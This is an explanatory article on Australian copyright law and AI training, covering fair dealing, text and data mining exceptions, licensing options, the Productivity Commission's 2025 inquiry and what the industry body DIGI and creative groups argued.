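# The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) and the Australian debate over copyright and AI training

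## Australian copyright law and AI training before 2025

The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) is the industry association for large digital platforms in Australia, and its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, TikTok and Spotify. Companies copy books, songs, films and journalism to train AI models, and the dispute is over whether developers working in Australia should need the owners' permission to do so and what the owners should receive in return. In October 2025 the government, in a release from the Attorney-General's Department, ruled out an exception that would have allowed such copying for free. Most of the rules in dispute are much older than generative AI.

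### Why training needs permission

To train an AI model, a developer first assembles a dataset of digital files of web pages, books, images and recordings. Software then processes the files and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. The files must be on the developer's machines for this to happen, so even a developer that deletes them afterwards has made copies. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), an interim report from the Australian Government's independent economic research and advisory body, attributes the need for permission to this copying.

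Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but anyone can use the underlying facts and ideas. A person can read a history of the gold rush, learn from it and write another without duplicating the book, but training an AI model on it requires making a copy.

Under section 36(1) of the *Copyright Act 1968* (AustLII, 1968), a person infringes copyright by doing "in Australia", without the owner's licence, any act covered by the copyright, such as reproducing the work. Section 43B excuses some temporary copies made during a technical process. However, *Data and text mining* (2013), by the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), the federal body that advises on changes to the law, concluded that section 43B was unlikely to cover data and text mining. A developer would therefore need a licence or another exception.

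### Fair dealing and fair use

Australia's main copyright exceptions are called fair dealing. To qualify, the copying must be fair and must serve a purpose on a closed list, which includes research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, reporting news, and giving a person with a disability access to the material. The Australian Digital Alliance, a group that campaigns for broader exceptions, also lists professional advice. Fair dealing doesn't cover copying for any other purpose, however harmless.

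For research or study, section 40(2) sets out five matters that bear on fairness:

- the purpose and character of the dealing;
- the nature of the work;
- whether the copier could have obtained the work within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price;
- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value;
- where the copier took only part of the work, how much of the whole that part amounts to and how substantial it is.

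The Act, available on AustLII, also treats copying for research or study as automatically fair if the copier takes no more than a "reasonable portion", which for most published books means 10% or a single chapter. The ALRC doubted that data mining could qualify as research or study when it requires copying whole datasets, because that goes well beyond a reasonable portion. Exceeding the limit only removes the automatic protection, and the copier can still argue that the copying is fair under the five factors. That might be enough for a university laboratory, and the Productivity Commission accepted that models built as part of research could come within the exception. But *What AI and copyright means for Australian data centre operators*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports a general view that the fair dealing purposes are too narrow to cover large commercial training.

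United States law has no closed list of permitted purposes. Under fair use, any kind of use may be lawful if a court finds it fair. The two countries use similar factors to assess fairness because, according to the ALRC's *The fairness factors*, the committee that proposed Australia's list of factors in 1976 drew on the fair use section then before the US Congress. However, Australia did not adopt the US approach of applying those factors to uses for any purpose.

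Fair use has helped people who analyse text by machine. In a case about HathiTrust, a digital library of scanned books, a US trial judge held that text searching and computational analysis were fair use, according to the ALRC's *Text and data mining*. But fair use is a defence, and a developer who relies on it in court can lose. The Productivity Commission cites *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a US case about AI training, as a sign that whether a use is fair depends on the facts of each case.

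### The same novel in Sydney and in Virginia

Suppose a company wants to put a 100,000-word Australian novel in a training dataset. The novel is still in print, and the company has a digital file of it but no licence.

If the company loads the file onto a server in Sydney, it reproduces the novel in Australia and section 36(1) applies. The company might describe its training as research, but a court could well doubt that for a commercial product. Even if the court agreed, the reasonable portion would be 10,000 words or one chapter, and the company has copied the whole novel. It must therefore argue the five factors, most of which seem to weigh against it. The use is commercial, the work is creative, and anyone can buy a copy at the ordinary price. The effect on the market is more open to argument and would depend on evidence of lost sales or licence fees.

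If the company instead loads the file onto a server in Virginia, no reproduction takes place in Australia, so section 36(1) does not apply, even though the novelist lives in Melbourne. On the wording of the section, the result is the same if a manager in Sydney gave the order, because authorising an act infringes only if the act itself happens in Australia. A copy made in Sydney on the way to Virginia would still be a reproduction in Australia. Otherwise, the novelist would have to rely on US law, and the company would plead fair use.

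Australians can then use the finished model through a website while the training copies stay in Virginia, outside the Act. The Productivity Commission described roughly this situation, observing that companies train large models overseas and that Australians can generally still use them. Whether something the model writes for an Australian user infringes copyright is a separate question from whether the training did.

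The territorial limit also applies to moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection to a work. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Love is in the Air case* (2020) describes a claim that a band and Air France had altered an Australian song for an international marketing campaign. The judge rejected the claim because acts outside Australia cannot infringe moral rights under the Act.

Rights holders resent that strong Australian protection does little for them once the copying moves offshore. One possible response is to require any AI system offered in Australia to comply with Australian copyright law, wherever the developer trained it. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Australia's Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining* argues that this also has a drawback, because it might make foreign models more expensive or unavailable in Australia.

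### Text and data mining exceptions

A text and data mining (TDM) exception lets people copy protected works for machine analysis, which may include AI training, without the owner's permission. It also covers uses such as a medical researcher running software over thousands of journal articles to find links between genes and disease. The owner keeps the copyright, so republishing the articles would still infringe it, but the owner can no longer forbid or charge for the copying that the analysis requires.

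How much copyright owners lose under these exceptions depends on the drafting, which varies widely between countries. The European Union has two exceptions, both in its 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 covers scientific research and gives owners no opt-out. Article 4 covers mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, but owners can exclude a work by reserving it. The EU's AI Act refers to these rules in its provisions on AI developers. The Productivity Commission reads a 2024 German case against LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, as support for applying them to training.

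Both AI developers and rights holders have criticised the Article 4 opt-out. OpenAI told the UK government in April 2025 that the EU lacked clear technical standards for opting out, which left developers and rights holders unsure what counted as a valid reservation. Copyright Agency (2025), the Australian collecting society for text and images, quoted this remark when arguing against an exception. In October 2026 a group of rights holders' organisations told the Australian prime minister, in a letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), that opt-outs fail in practice and that requiring developers to have lawful access to a work is a weak safeguard. These are lobbying positions, but the complaint that the mechanism is unreliable is harder to attribute to self-interest when both an AI company and a publishers' alliance make it.

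The United Kingdom allows text and data mining only for non-commercial research. Its government opened a consultation on a wider exception in December 2024. Pinsent Masons reports that the government decided in 2026 not to extend the exception for AI training. The EU's rules may also change, since the directive is under formal review and the European Parliament has proposed a licensing fee.

Japan and Singapore are more permissive. According to the Productivity Commission in August 2025, Japanese law allows text and data mining for "non-enjoyment" purposes, where the user treats the work as data rather than consuming it as a work. A company may therefore analyse a novel for its statistical patterns, and the law does not generally limit this to non-commercial use. Singapore has both a specific exception for text and data mining and a broader fair use exception.

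Australia could write an exception for text and data mining as a specific permission with fixed conditions, as the EU and the UK did, or as a new fair dealing purpose. Under the second design, which the Productivity Commission floated in 2025, mining would join the closed list of fair dealing purposes, and each act of mining would still have to be fair. This requirement protects copyright owners against the worst uses but makes it hard to know in advance what is lawful. The Kluwer Copyright Blog warned that Australians litigate so little that the courts might take decades to settle the question.

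### Four ways of licensing

If no copyright exception applies, a developer in Australia needs a licence to train AI on copyrighted work. The four kinds of licence differ mainly in how much say the copyright owner has.

| Licence | Who consents | Who sets the price | Who receives the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voluntary | The owner | The owner and the developer, by negotiation | The owner |
| Voluntary collective | Each owner who authorises a collecting society | The society and the developer; either can involve the Copyright Tribunal | The society, which passes it on to participating owners |
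| Extended collective | The society's members; the licence also covers non-members, usually with a right to opt out | The society and the developer | The society, for members and non-members |
| Statutory | Parliament; the owner cannot refuse | The parties or, if they cannot agree, the Copyright Tribunal | Usually a collecting society, for the owners |

Pinsent Masons mentions existing direct deals between Nine and Microsoft and between News Corp Australia and OpenAI. Such deals suit large publishers with a lot of valuable material and lawyers to negotiate over it. If the copyright owner who signs is a publisher, the author's share depends on the author's contract with that publisher.

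A collecting society licenses works on behalf of many owners and distributes the fees. The best-known Australian ones are Copyright Agency, APRA AMCOS for music and Screenrights for film and television. In mid-2025 Copyright Agency extended its annual business licence so that staff could put news articles into prompts for workplace AI tools. This is a much more limited use than training a model, but in March 2026 the society began consulting its members on licences for training as well (Copyright Agency, 2026). A developer that thinks a society's fee is unreasonable can go to the Copyright Tribunal, a specialist body (Milicevic and Giles, *Copyright and AI*, 2025).

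Voluntary licensing, whether direct or collective, works poorly for content on the open web, because its owners are numerous, hard to identify and seldom in the business of selling licences. The Kluwer Copyright Blog notes that a developer who wants to scrape many sites has no single place to get the licences. An extended collective licence is one answer, since it lets a collecting society license works by people who never joined. Australia has no such scheme for AI, though one of the two government proposals leaked in September 2026 takes this form, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

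Collecting societies disagree about an extended licensing scheme. Screenrights (2025) supports one as a way of bringing smaller owners into licensing. Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), a submission to the government's consultative group on copyright and AI, argues that for text and images it would add little to existing voluntary licences and cost too much to administer. The two societies represent different kinds of material, so both could be right. Thomsons' *The copyright dilemma of AI* points out that the licence is worth less to developers if many owners opt out.

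A statutory licence lets people use copyright material without the owner's permission, in return for payment. Australia has used these licences for decades in schools, government and broadcasting. A school notifies the collecting society that it will pay "equitable remuneration", a fair fee, and can start copying before the fee is set. Copyright Agency says that the schemes for education and government can already cover some AI-related uses, such as a teacher putting a worksheet into a chatbot prompt, so long as the purpose is solely educational. But statutory licences can set the wrong price. The one for broadcasting sound recordings has old caps on fees, which prevent the Copyright Tribunal from considering what the recordings are worth.

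### The Law Reform Commission and "non-expressive" use

Australia could have settled much of this before generative AI arrived. After an 18-month inquiry that received 870 submissions, the ALRC's *Copyright and the digital economy* (2014) recommended replacing the closed list of fair dealing purposes with a fair use exception. Failing that, the ALRC wanted a new fair dealing exception with a longer list of purposes, including "incidental or technical use".

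Its reasoning on mining relied on an idea it called non-expressive use. The example came from a brief by American scholars, in which a program searches *Moby Dick* and reports that "whale" appears 1,119 times and "dinosaur" not at all. The program has to copy the whole novel to count the words, but it produces only two facts, which nobody would read in place of the book. The argument is that copyright protects expression, so copying that never delivers the expression to a reader takes nothing the author was entitled to sell.

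The ALRC expected courts to weigh the fairness factors in each case rather than treat all mining as fair. A commercial purpose would generally count against the user, but copying entire works could be fair. The ALRC also thought that a user who declined a licence offered on reasonable terms would find it harder to show that the copying was fair. As more collecting societies offer AI licences, that point increasingly favours copyright owners.

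Submissions to that inquiry made arguments similar to those in the current debate over AI training. Google argued that data mining had public benefits whether a university or a private company did it. Publishers replied that the licensing market being young was not evidence of market failure, and that an exception would discourage the cooperation needed to develop it. Copyright Agency made a similar argument in December 2025, saying it knew of no unmet need for licences among Australian AI developers.

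Generative AI complicates the *Moby Dick* argument because a model trained on novels, unlike a word count, can write fiction, some of which may sell to the same readers. The ALRC accepted the case for non-expressive use only to the extent that the use did not substitute for the original. Training may still look like analysis, but it is harder to say that it leaves the author's market untouched when the resulting model can write prose.

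No government adopted the Australian Law Reform Commission's (ALRC) recommendation to introduce fair use. The Productivity Commission also endorsed fair use in a 2016 draft report on intellectual property, which mentioned text and data mining among the uses the exception would allow. In 2017 the government indicated that it was not inclined to introduce fair use. So when the Productivity Commission returned to the subject in August 2025, it asked instead about a narrower version of the ALRC's second choice, a fair dealing exception for text and data mining.

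## What DIGI has said about copyright and AI training

DIGI took part in the inquiry that led to this proposal, but it is unclear whether DIGI wanted the exception. Microsoft, a DIGI member, asked for an exception in its own name, and other technology industry groups also asked for one. DIGI's best-documented statements are about other subjects.

### Members, codes and the shared-interest rule

In a letter to the federal arts department, DIGI (2026) named Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Yahoo among its members, along with the streaming services Spotify and Twitch, the social platforms TikTok, Snap, Pinterest and Discord, and two online sellers, eBay and HelloFresh. Some of them train large AI models, while others mainly stream music, host conversations or sell things.

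DIGI's membership has changed over time. In a letter to the Treasury about competition rules, DIGI (2023) named nine founding members: Apple, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, TikTok, Twitter, Snap and Yahoo. Microsoft and Spotify were not among them.

Much of DIGI's work is writing industry codes, which are rules that companies in a sector draft for themselves. On its website, DIGI lists codes on online safety, scams, and disinformation and misinformation. Some have legal force. For example, DIGI and other associations drafted codes to protect young people from age-inappropriate material, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, registered them into law.

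DIGI groups its work under online harms, data privacy, consumer protection and the digital economy. Copyright has no heading of its own, although it could fit under the digital economy.

DIGI also has a rule that it works on matters of shared interest to all its founding members and "never on the singular interests of individual members". A request from Microsoft therefore does not commit DIGI to anything. The rule also seems to give founding members more say than others. The 2026 letter does not identify the founding members, but if the 2023 list still applies, they include Google and Meta and exclude Microsoft and Spotify.

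### DIGI's part in the Productivity Commission's inquiry

DIGI's website lists a submission to the Productivity Commission's data and digital inquiry, dated 20 June 2025. The Commission lists two DIGI submissions, numbered 42 and 759, and the June document is almost certainly number 42. The Commission had not yet published its interim report, and the inquiry's terms of reference did not mention copyright, so DIGI had no particular prompt to discuss it.

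That month DIGI was promoting a different argument about productivity. It had commissioned the consultancy Oxford Economics to estimate the consumer surplus from free and low-cost digital services, which is the value people get beyond what they pay. In a media release, DIGI (2025) put the figure at $82 billion a year, or $7,836 per household, and linked it to the Commission's inquiry. Social networking accounted for $16.4 billion and search engines for $11.2 billion. Sunita Bose, DIGI's managing director, called for policies that address safety, privacy and access while preserving the benefits of these services. The release does not mention AI or copyright. The estimate would not help much in the copyright debate, because consumer surplus measures users' gains and leaves out any losses to the people who make the content.

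DIGI also met the Commission. The music collecting society APRA AMCOS complained in its *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology Interim Report Response* (12 September 2025) that commissioners had met more than ten technology businesses and advocacy groups, including DIGI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but had interviewed only one creator group. It added that the Commission had not included Creative Australia or Screen Australia, the government's arts and screen agencies.

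The Commission's final report, published in December 2025, lists DIGI among the participants the Commission consulted. The list also includes APRA AMCOS, Creative Australia, and organisations for writers, publishers, record companies and screen producers, but not Screen Australia. It gives no dates, so the Commission may have met most of the creative groups only after the interim report, and APRA AMCOS's complaint about the earlier period could still be right.

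DIGI met the Commission, but the list does not give the subject of each meeting. The inquiry also covered data access, privacy law and digital financial reporting, and privacy is one of DIGI's main areas of work, so the meeting alone does not show that DIGI argued for a copyright exception.

### The second submission

The Commission released its interim report on 5 August 2025 and took submissions until 15 September. DIGI's second submission appears to respond to that report, since the Commission cites it when describing reactions to the draft recommendations on AI regulation. DIGI asked the government to give regulators the resources to assess how far existing laws cover AI. It wanted both industry-specific and economy-wide regulators to do this in every sector where people will use AI.

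The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had already reviewed its legislation in this way. It found the legislation largely suitable for products that use AI, but said some definitions needed further work. DIGI in effect asks for the money and staff to do the same elsewhere. Its request is close to the Commission's view that governments should look for gaps in existing law before writing AI-specific rules.

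This principle could support either side of the copyright debate. The Copyright Act already requires a licence for AI training in Australia, so a publisher could say that existing law covers the matter and needs no change. A developer could answer that a review would expose a gap, and the Commission presented copyright as a case study in how AI can create gaps in the law. DIGI's request for resources is consistent with both readings.

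DIGI was less visible than other technology organisations in the Commission's work on copyright. The Commission held a roundtable on the subject on 30 September 2025. Four of the 15 listed participants came from the technology industry: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies. DIGI is not on the list, although two of its members are. When the Commission summarised the arguments for and against a text and data mining exception, it quoted Microsoft for the technology side.

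DIGI may still have discussed the exception in its submissions, since the Commission quoted only a few of the hundreds of submissions it received on the subject. DIGI could also have stated a view in the government's AI consultations of 2023 and 2024, the Senate's inquiry into AI, or the government's Copyright and AI Reference Group (CAIRG). Its position on the exception is best treated as unknown.

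Some descriptions of the campaign for an exception are broad enough to include DIGI, but they are not evidence of what DIGI itself asked for. The collecting society Copyright Agency attributed the push mainly to "multinational companies and their representatives" in its *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025). When the government ruled out the exception in October 2025, the Attorney-General's Department referred to "some in the technology sector".

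### The 2026 letter on cultural policy

DIGI came closer to the subject in its letter of 9 June 2026 about the next phase of Australia's National Cultural Policy. It wrote that rapid advances in AI were changing how people produce, distribute, discover and experience creative work, and that this created "both opportunities and challenges for creators and policy". The passage does not discuss the use of creative work as training data or indicate whether DIGI supports a copyright exception.

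DIGI was much more definite about quotas and mandated prominence. A quota requires a service to supply a certain share of Australian material, while a prominence rule requires the service to make it easy to find. DIGI argued that these measures suit broadcasting, where a station sends the same programme to everyone, but not digital services, where each user's searches and choices shape what appears. It called them "not feasible" on highly personalised services and said that, even if a service could apply them, they would have unintended consequences for users, creators and competition.

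This argument is probably weaker on feasibility, since a service that can recommend songs based on a listener's habits can presumably also factor in where the songs come from. The objection that listeners might get recommendations they don't want is more plausible.

These quotas are separate from copyright. Requiring a music service to make one in five of its recommendations an Australian song might bring the songwriter more listeners and royalties, but it would not affect whether an AI developer could copy the song for training. A songwriter could also have full control over the use of their songs in AI training and still be hard to find on the service. DIGI's opposition to quotas is therefore little evidence of its view on licensing.

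### What Microsoft and other technology groups asked for

Microsoft told the Commission that it supported clear text and data mining exceptions for analysing publicly available data, including for AI development. It said the law should continue to protect expressive works, a position that resembles the Law Reform Commission's earlier distinction between analysing a work and enjoying it. Microsoft also cited a UK study that found a commercial exception would increase investment in other fields, including scientific research, legal and financial analysis, and healthcare.

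The size of that benefit is uncertain. The Productivity Commission cites modelling by the consultancy Europe Economics, which estimated that a commercial exception in the UK would raise investment in activities related to text and data mining by £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion. The Commission considered this very modest for an economy the size of the UK's and said no equivalent modelling existed for Australia.

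The Tech Council's argument was more about where companies would train and host AI models. Its chair, Scott Farquhar, a former chief executive of the software company Atlassian, said Australia could host data centres for all of Southeast Asia but that its copyright law was out of step with other countries. He pointed to fair use in the United States and text and data mining exceptions in Europe. He argued that Australian law discouraged companies, including those founded in Australia, from doing this work there.

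Farquhar is right that the United States and Europe have exceptions that Australia lacks, but the US case law is unsettled and the EU lets copyright owners opt out. The claim about hosting is also harder to follow than the claim about training, because the large-scale copying happens during training. The Commission agreed that copyright made Australia less attractive for training, but noted that electricity prices and the supply of skilled workers also matter. APRA AMCOS pointed out that data centre capacity was growing faster in Malaysia, which has no such exception, than in Singapore, which has one. That comparison is weak evidence at best, since APRA AMCOS also noted that Singapore has high power and water costs.

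I think Meta, a DIGI member and AI developer, has made the strongest practical argument. In 2023 papers that the Commission cites, Meta said that developers train large language models on billions of pieces of text from millions of websites, and that arranging a licence for each piece can cost more than the piece is worth to the developer. Meta also argued that easily licensed material is not an adequate substitute, because a system trained on stock photographs might recognise an elephant in a magazine but miss one in a child's drawing.

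This is a good argument about open web material, but a much weaker one about novels, recorded music and films, whose owners are usually easy to find and already sell licences. A general exception would cover both kinds of material.

In comments filed on 15 September 2025, the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies internationally, recommended a copyright exception specifically for AI training (BSA, 2025). It also asked the Commission to focus regulation on high-risk uses of AI and to define the responsibilities of the different companies that build and supply AI systems.

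The Commission quotes a warning from the Australian Information Industry Association, another technology industry body, that uncertainty about AI regulation was causing businesses to wait and dampening investment. The association favoured existing regulatory frameworks and wanted any new laws to cover only high-risk uses until the technology's direction was clearer. As with DIGI, these views on regulation do not establish a position on copyright, which is a separate question. The Tech Council, for example, wanted the government to delay mandatory AI rules, while its chair wanted copyright law changed.

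According to Limelight's *Australian government rules out text and data mining (TDM) exception*, the groups that had sought the exception included the Tech Council, the Business Council of Australia and several global technology companies. The Tech Council then turned to CAIRG, where it hoped to help develop a framework giving certainty to both AI developers and artists, according to iTnews' *Government rules out AI training exemption in copyright laws*.

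### Possible reasons for DIGI's low profile

DIGI's low profile on copyright may reflect its members' different interests in licensing, though this is an inference. Spotify's business depends on licensed music, so it has reason to stay on good terms with rights holders. Google, Meta and Microsoft could save money under an exception, but they also pay for some material or have agreements for access to it. The Commission lists agreements between Meta and the image library Shutterstock, Microsoft and the academic publisher Informa, and Google and the discussion site Reddit. Google also owns YouTube, which lets users choose whether outside developers may train on their videos. HelloFresh, which sells meal kits, presumably has little at stake.

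DIGI's shared-interest rule would keep it from taking a side if its founding members disagreed, but different business models do not prove that they disagree. Spotify might welcome a copyright exception for its own AI work, and it may not be one of the founding members, whose objections would count under the rule.

A simpler explanation for DIGI's low profile is that it specialises in online safety, scams and privacy, and that Microsoft, the Tech Council and the Business Software Alliance were already pressing for changes to copyright law. This seems more likely to me because it does not assume a hidden dispute among DIGI's members. If it is right, DIGI's low profile is a poor guide to whether it supports an exception.

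## The Productivity Commission's proposal, the creative sector's response and the final report

The Productivity Commission included a case study of about five pages on copyright in its interim report of 5 August 2025. It listed three options: leave the law unchanged, make licensing easier, or add a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. It asked for feedback on whether copyright needed reform, what benefits and drawbacks an exception would have, and whether it should cover commercial uses.

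The Commission did not recommend an exception and told senators so in September, according to Sinha (2025), in *August report didn't recommend AI copyright exemptions, Australian economic adviser says*. But The Guardian described the report as proposing to implement one, and many artists read it that way too. The report discussed the exception more than the other options. The Commission's chair, Danielle Wood, had also publicly suggested that changes to copyright law could help local AI companies compete globally, according to Startup Daily's *AI is ‘taking money away’ from content creators, Senate committee told* (2025).

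### The case for an exception

The Productivity Commission claimed only modest benefits from a copyright exception. It thought an exception was unlikely to affect Australians' access to large models trained overseas, and it could not tell whether one would bring any of that training to Australia.

The Commission thought smaller models that need little computing power were more likely to benefit, such as those that research institutions or medical technology firms might build for a single task. It did not explain why, but a university team is presumably less able than Google to move its training overseas.

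The Commission also stressed that an exception would not be a "blank cheque", because each use would still have to be fair. If courts considered the effect on the work's market, as they do for research or study, copying medical articles to look for drug interactions might be fair, while copying crime novels to build a crime-writing tool might not. This safeguard depends on someone suing, so it does little for an author who doesn't know which books a developer copied or can't afford a court case.

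### Consent and payment

The Commission had received more than 400 submissions on copyright by the end of September. Creative organisations mainly wanted developers to ask permission and pay.

The Australian Society of Authors (2025), which has about 4,200 members, was surveying writers and illustrators at the time. Of roughly 400 respondents, 98% thought AI companies should ask permission and 92% wanted compensation for past training. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey. The society also cited a poll in which 82% of respondents said copyright law should not change and should keep protecting creative work so that artists are compensated. That wording may have encouraged agreement.

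A statutory licence would meet the demand for payment but not the separate demand for permission. Meta's argument about the cost of licensing millions of websites doesn't explain why a novelist with a publisher and an agent should lose the right to refuse.

Much of the anger was about copying that had already happened. Almost 1,900 members told the Australian Society of Authors that about 12,000 books were in LibGen, a pirate library that the society says Meta used for training. The children's author Sally Rippin found 67 of her books there, according to the society's *‘It’s not copy-charity. It’s copyright’* (2025). A joint submission by screen and writers' guilds, under the name ASIG, rejected any proposal to "retroactively legalise this theft".

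An Australian exception would not have done that. The society itself understood that the copying took place in the United States, where Australian copyright law doesn't apply. For the same reason, rejecting an exception doesn't compensate these authors, though it preserves their right to refuse copying in Australia.

The society proposed a mandatory code of conduct for any company offering generative AI in Australia. Developers would have to disclose the copyrighted works they had trained on, pay Australian creators for works already used, and license any future use. Unlike copyright law, the code could apply to companies that train overseas, though some might withdraw their products rather than comply. In its final report, the Productivity Commission considered mandatory disclosure but did not recommend a rule requiring it. It set out the argument that owners can't enforce their rights without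 knowing what developers copied, and the counterargument that disclosure would help competitors replicate a valuable dataset.

### Existing licensing deals

Rights holders argued that developers could simply buy licences. For example, HarperCollins had offered authors US$2,500 per title for a three-year licence to train AI on some of its older nonfiction, and authors could choose whether to take part. The Australian Society of Authors identified the developer in the deal as Microsoft.

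Copyright Agency pointed to an August 2025 deal between Google and the news agency AAP. It also named two Australian start-ups, Maincode and Sovereign Australia AI, that planned to build models from legally sourced content and pay rights holders. It said neither start-up had described copyright law as an obstacle. The start-ups' plans showed that some developers were willing to pay, but not that they could build a competitive model this way.

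A licence can also include conditions that an exception can't. The Productivity Commission describes an agreement between ElevenLabs, whose software generates music, and the rights holders Merlin and Kobalt. The agreement requires ElevenLabs to stop users from putting artists' names or song titles in their prompts. A songwriter who worries about imitations may value that more than the licence fee.

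The Commission largely accepted this argument for books, music, film and journalism. It concluded that voluntary licensing of these works needed no change in the law and that the government should let the market develop.

Some later evidence suggests that the market has been slow. In September 2026 APRA AMCOS said that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. This is hard to reconcile with Google's deal with AAP unless APRA AMCOS meant only music or AI training. If it is right about music, licensing has made little progress in a field where the Commission expected it to be straightforward.

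### The missing economic analysis

The interim report's headline estimate was that AI would probably add more than $116 billion to Australian economic activity over a decade. APRA AMCOS called this figure a central justification for the exception and complained that the Commission had not properly explained it. That complaint is overstated, since the report has an appendix on estimating AI's productivity effects. The larger problem is that the figure is almost irrelevant to copyright, because it covers the gains from AI generally and the Commission thought Australians would have access to AI models with or without an exception.

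A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) also questioned whether productivity gains could justify an exception when there was good reason to doubt those gains.

The creative sector had a better argument about costs. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2025, the Commission admitted that it had not modelled how an exception would affect the creative economy or consulted major creative organisations, including those that collect royalties. Greens and Liberal senators accused it of "waving the white flag" on protecting artists, according to Brennan (2025) in *'It doesn't understand what a lounge room in Shepperton smells like'*.

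The technology industry was barely represented. Startup Daily reported that OpenAI had not responded to an invitation and that the Tech Council had said it had nobody available.

According to Crivellaro, in *‘Pay up’: artists, authors argue AI steals their work*, Commissioner Stephen King replied that modelling was a job for government and regulators and that the case study was a "tiny part of our report". That is a reasonable defence of a report that recommended nothing on copyright, but it would not have been enough to support an exception.

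Creative groups offered their own figures. APRA AMCOS valued the cultural and creative industries at $63.7 billion a year, while the Australian Society of Authors put the copyright industries at $124 billion. These figures show that a lot is at stake, but they do not measure how much of that value an exception would put at risk.

The Australian Writers' Guild's *Australian writers blast Productivity Commission's lack of modelling in AI Report* (2025) estimated that AI could eliminate $1.7 billion in wages and 2,000 creative jobs by 2035. APRA AMCOS had earlier commissioned a forecast that musicians' revenue in Australia and New Zealand would be 23% lower in 2028 than without AI. But Australian musicians will face competition from models trained in the United States regardless of Australian law. Neither side had an estimate of the exception's own effect.

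The Productivity Commission's final report added mostly mixed evidence on creators' incomes. In one survey, about 40% of translators and a slightly smaller share of illustrators reported losing income to AI. In another, 38% of musicians said they used AI in their work. Participants chose whether to respond, so the results may not hold for these professions as a whole.

The clearest damage was to websites. OpenAI's software crawled pages about 250 times for each visitor it sent to a website in 2024, and about 820 times in 2025. Crawling raises a site's server costs, and the site loses advertising and subscription income when people read a chatbot's summary instead of visiting. However, much of this loss comes from AI search and summaries rather than training.

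### Indigenous culture

The rapper Adam Briggs, a Yorta Yorta man, told the Senate hearing that an exception could undermine cultural protocols about who may tell a story and when. APRA AMCOS said an exception would contradict the Commission's 2022 report on Indigenous visual arts, which recommended new rights for traditional owners against unauthorised use of their cultural assets. Copyright Agency complained that the interim report had not mentioned the issue.

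The Productivity Commission acknowledged these concerns in its final report but ruled them out of scope because the government was already developing separate legislation. Copyright is poorly suited to protecting cultural rights because it usually belongs to an individual, expires 70 years after the author's death and does not cover ideas, whereas cultural rights belong to communities and may cover traditional knowledge indefinitely.

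Rejecting an exception would therefore leave most traditional knowledge as exposed as before. But the critics were right that an exception would have weakened the position of living Indigenous artists, who can currently refuse to let a developer in Australia copy their paintings.

### Why open web material is different

The Commission's final report is dated 10 December 2025 and came out on 19 December. Its most useful addition was to divide training material into three categories by how hard it is to license.

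| Category | Examples | Licensing for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Free to use | Works out of copyright; works under some open licences | Not needed |
| Straightforward to license | Books, academic articles, music, film; large platforms that sublicense users' posts | Direct deals and collective licences are emerging |
| Hard to license | Smaller websites; large platforms that do not sublicense users' posts | Mostly impractical so far |

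The Productivity Commission cites an estimate that there are more than 200 million active websites. Copyright arises automatically, so no complete register of owners exists, and many pages do not identify their author. If a developer set aside $100 million to license all the sites, each would receive about 50 cents, less than the cost of writing the owner an email. Owners would also have little reason to join a collecting society for such a small payment.

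Developers can't easily leave this material out. Common Crawl, which runs a free archive of web pages, estimates that the archive supplies 70–90% of the training tokens (small units of text, often parts of words) for many large language models. The Commission had no precise figure for how much of the archive is hard to license, and some of it is probably journalism that publishers would happily sell.

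The AI researcher and author Toby Walsh told the Senate hearing that developers did not technically need to train on copyrighted work without permission. APRA AMCOS cited a Swiss public language model that respects website owners' opt-outs. But honouring opt-outs is much easier than getting a licence for every page, as Australian law generally requires. The Swiss project therefore doesn't show that a developer could build a general-purpose model in Australia under current law.

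The Commission thought the licensing problem might ease. More platforms could change their terms of service to allow them to license users' posts. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, is developing tools that let websites block AI crawlers or charge them for each visit. Such tools would remove the need to find and contact every copyright owner, but only if crawlers can't get around them.

### Does copyright keep AI training out of Australia?

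The Productivity Commission saw copyright as only one of several things that make Australia less attractive for AI training, so changing the law might not be enough to attract developers.

The international evidence is weak. The Commission cited a UK investment estimate that compares a commercial exception with the non-commercial one the UK already has. Australia has neither, so it would start from a different point. The estimate also covers all activities related to text and data mining, not just AI training.

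ARIA (2025), the record industry's association, noted that the United States attracted US$109.1 billion of AI investment in 2024 without a text and data mining exception. This is true but misleading, because American developers rely on fair use instead. ARIA's doubt that an exception brings investment by itself is better supported. The European Union has had one since 2019, yet the Productivity Commission cites an estimate that it holds only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with almost three-quarters in the United States.

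More recently, So (2026) reported in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* that Anthropic was pushing to be able to train its model legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing. This is some evidence that copyright matters to at least one large developer, but weak evidence of how much investment would follow, because a company can want legal permission without intending to build much.

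Copyright is probably an obstacle to training general-purpose models in Australia. There is much less evidence that removing that obstacle would bring large economic benefits, and the Commission itself expects most of AI's benefits to come from using models rather than training them.

### Three uncertainties

The Productivity Commission identified three things that the government would need to know before changing the law.

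The first is how far overseas exceptions extend. More than 40 US cases against AI developers were under way in May 2025, and few had reached an appeal court. If US courts eventually require licences, developers will have to pay in both countries, and Australia will look more competitive without any reform. If the courts allow training without payment, Australian law will remain a disadvantage.

Another question is whether AI training reduces the incentive to create new Australian work. Illustrators may lose work to AI, but it may also make them faster, and some will earn licence fees. The Commission warned that a fall in new work by humans could also slow AI progress, because developers need new material.

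It was also unclear whether a licensing market for open web material would develop by itself. This depends partly on American courts, since developers have little reason to pay for web pages in Australia if they can copy them for free in the United States.

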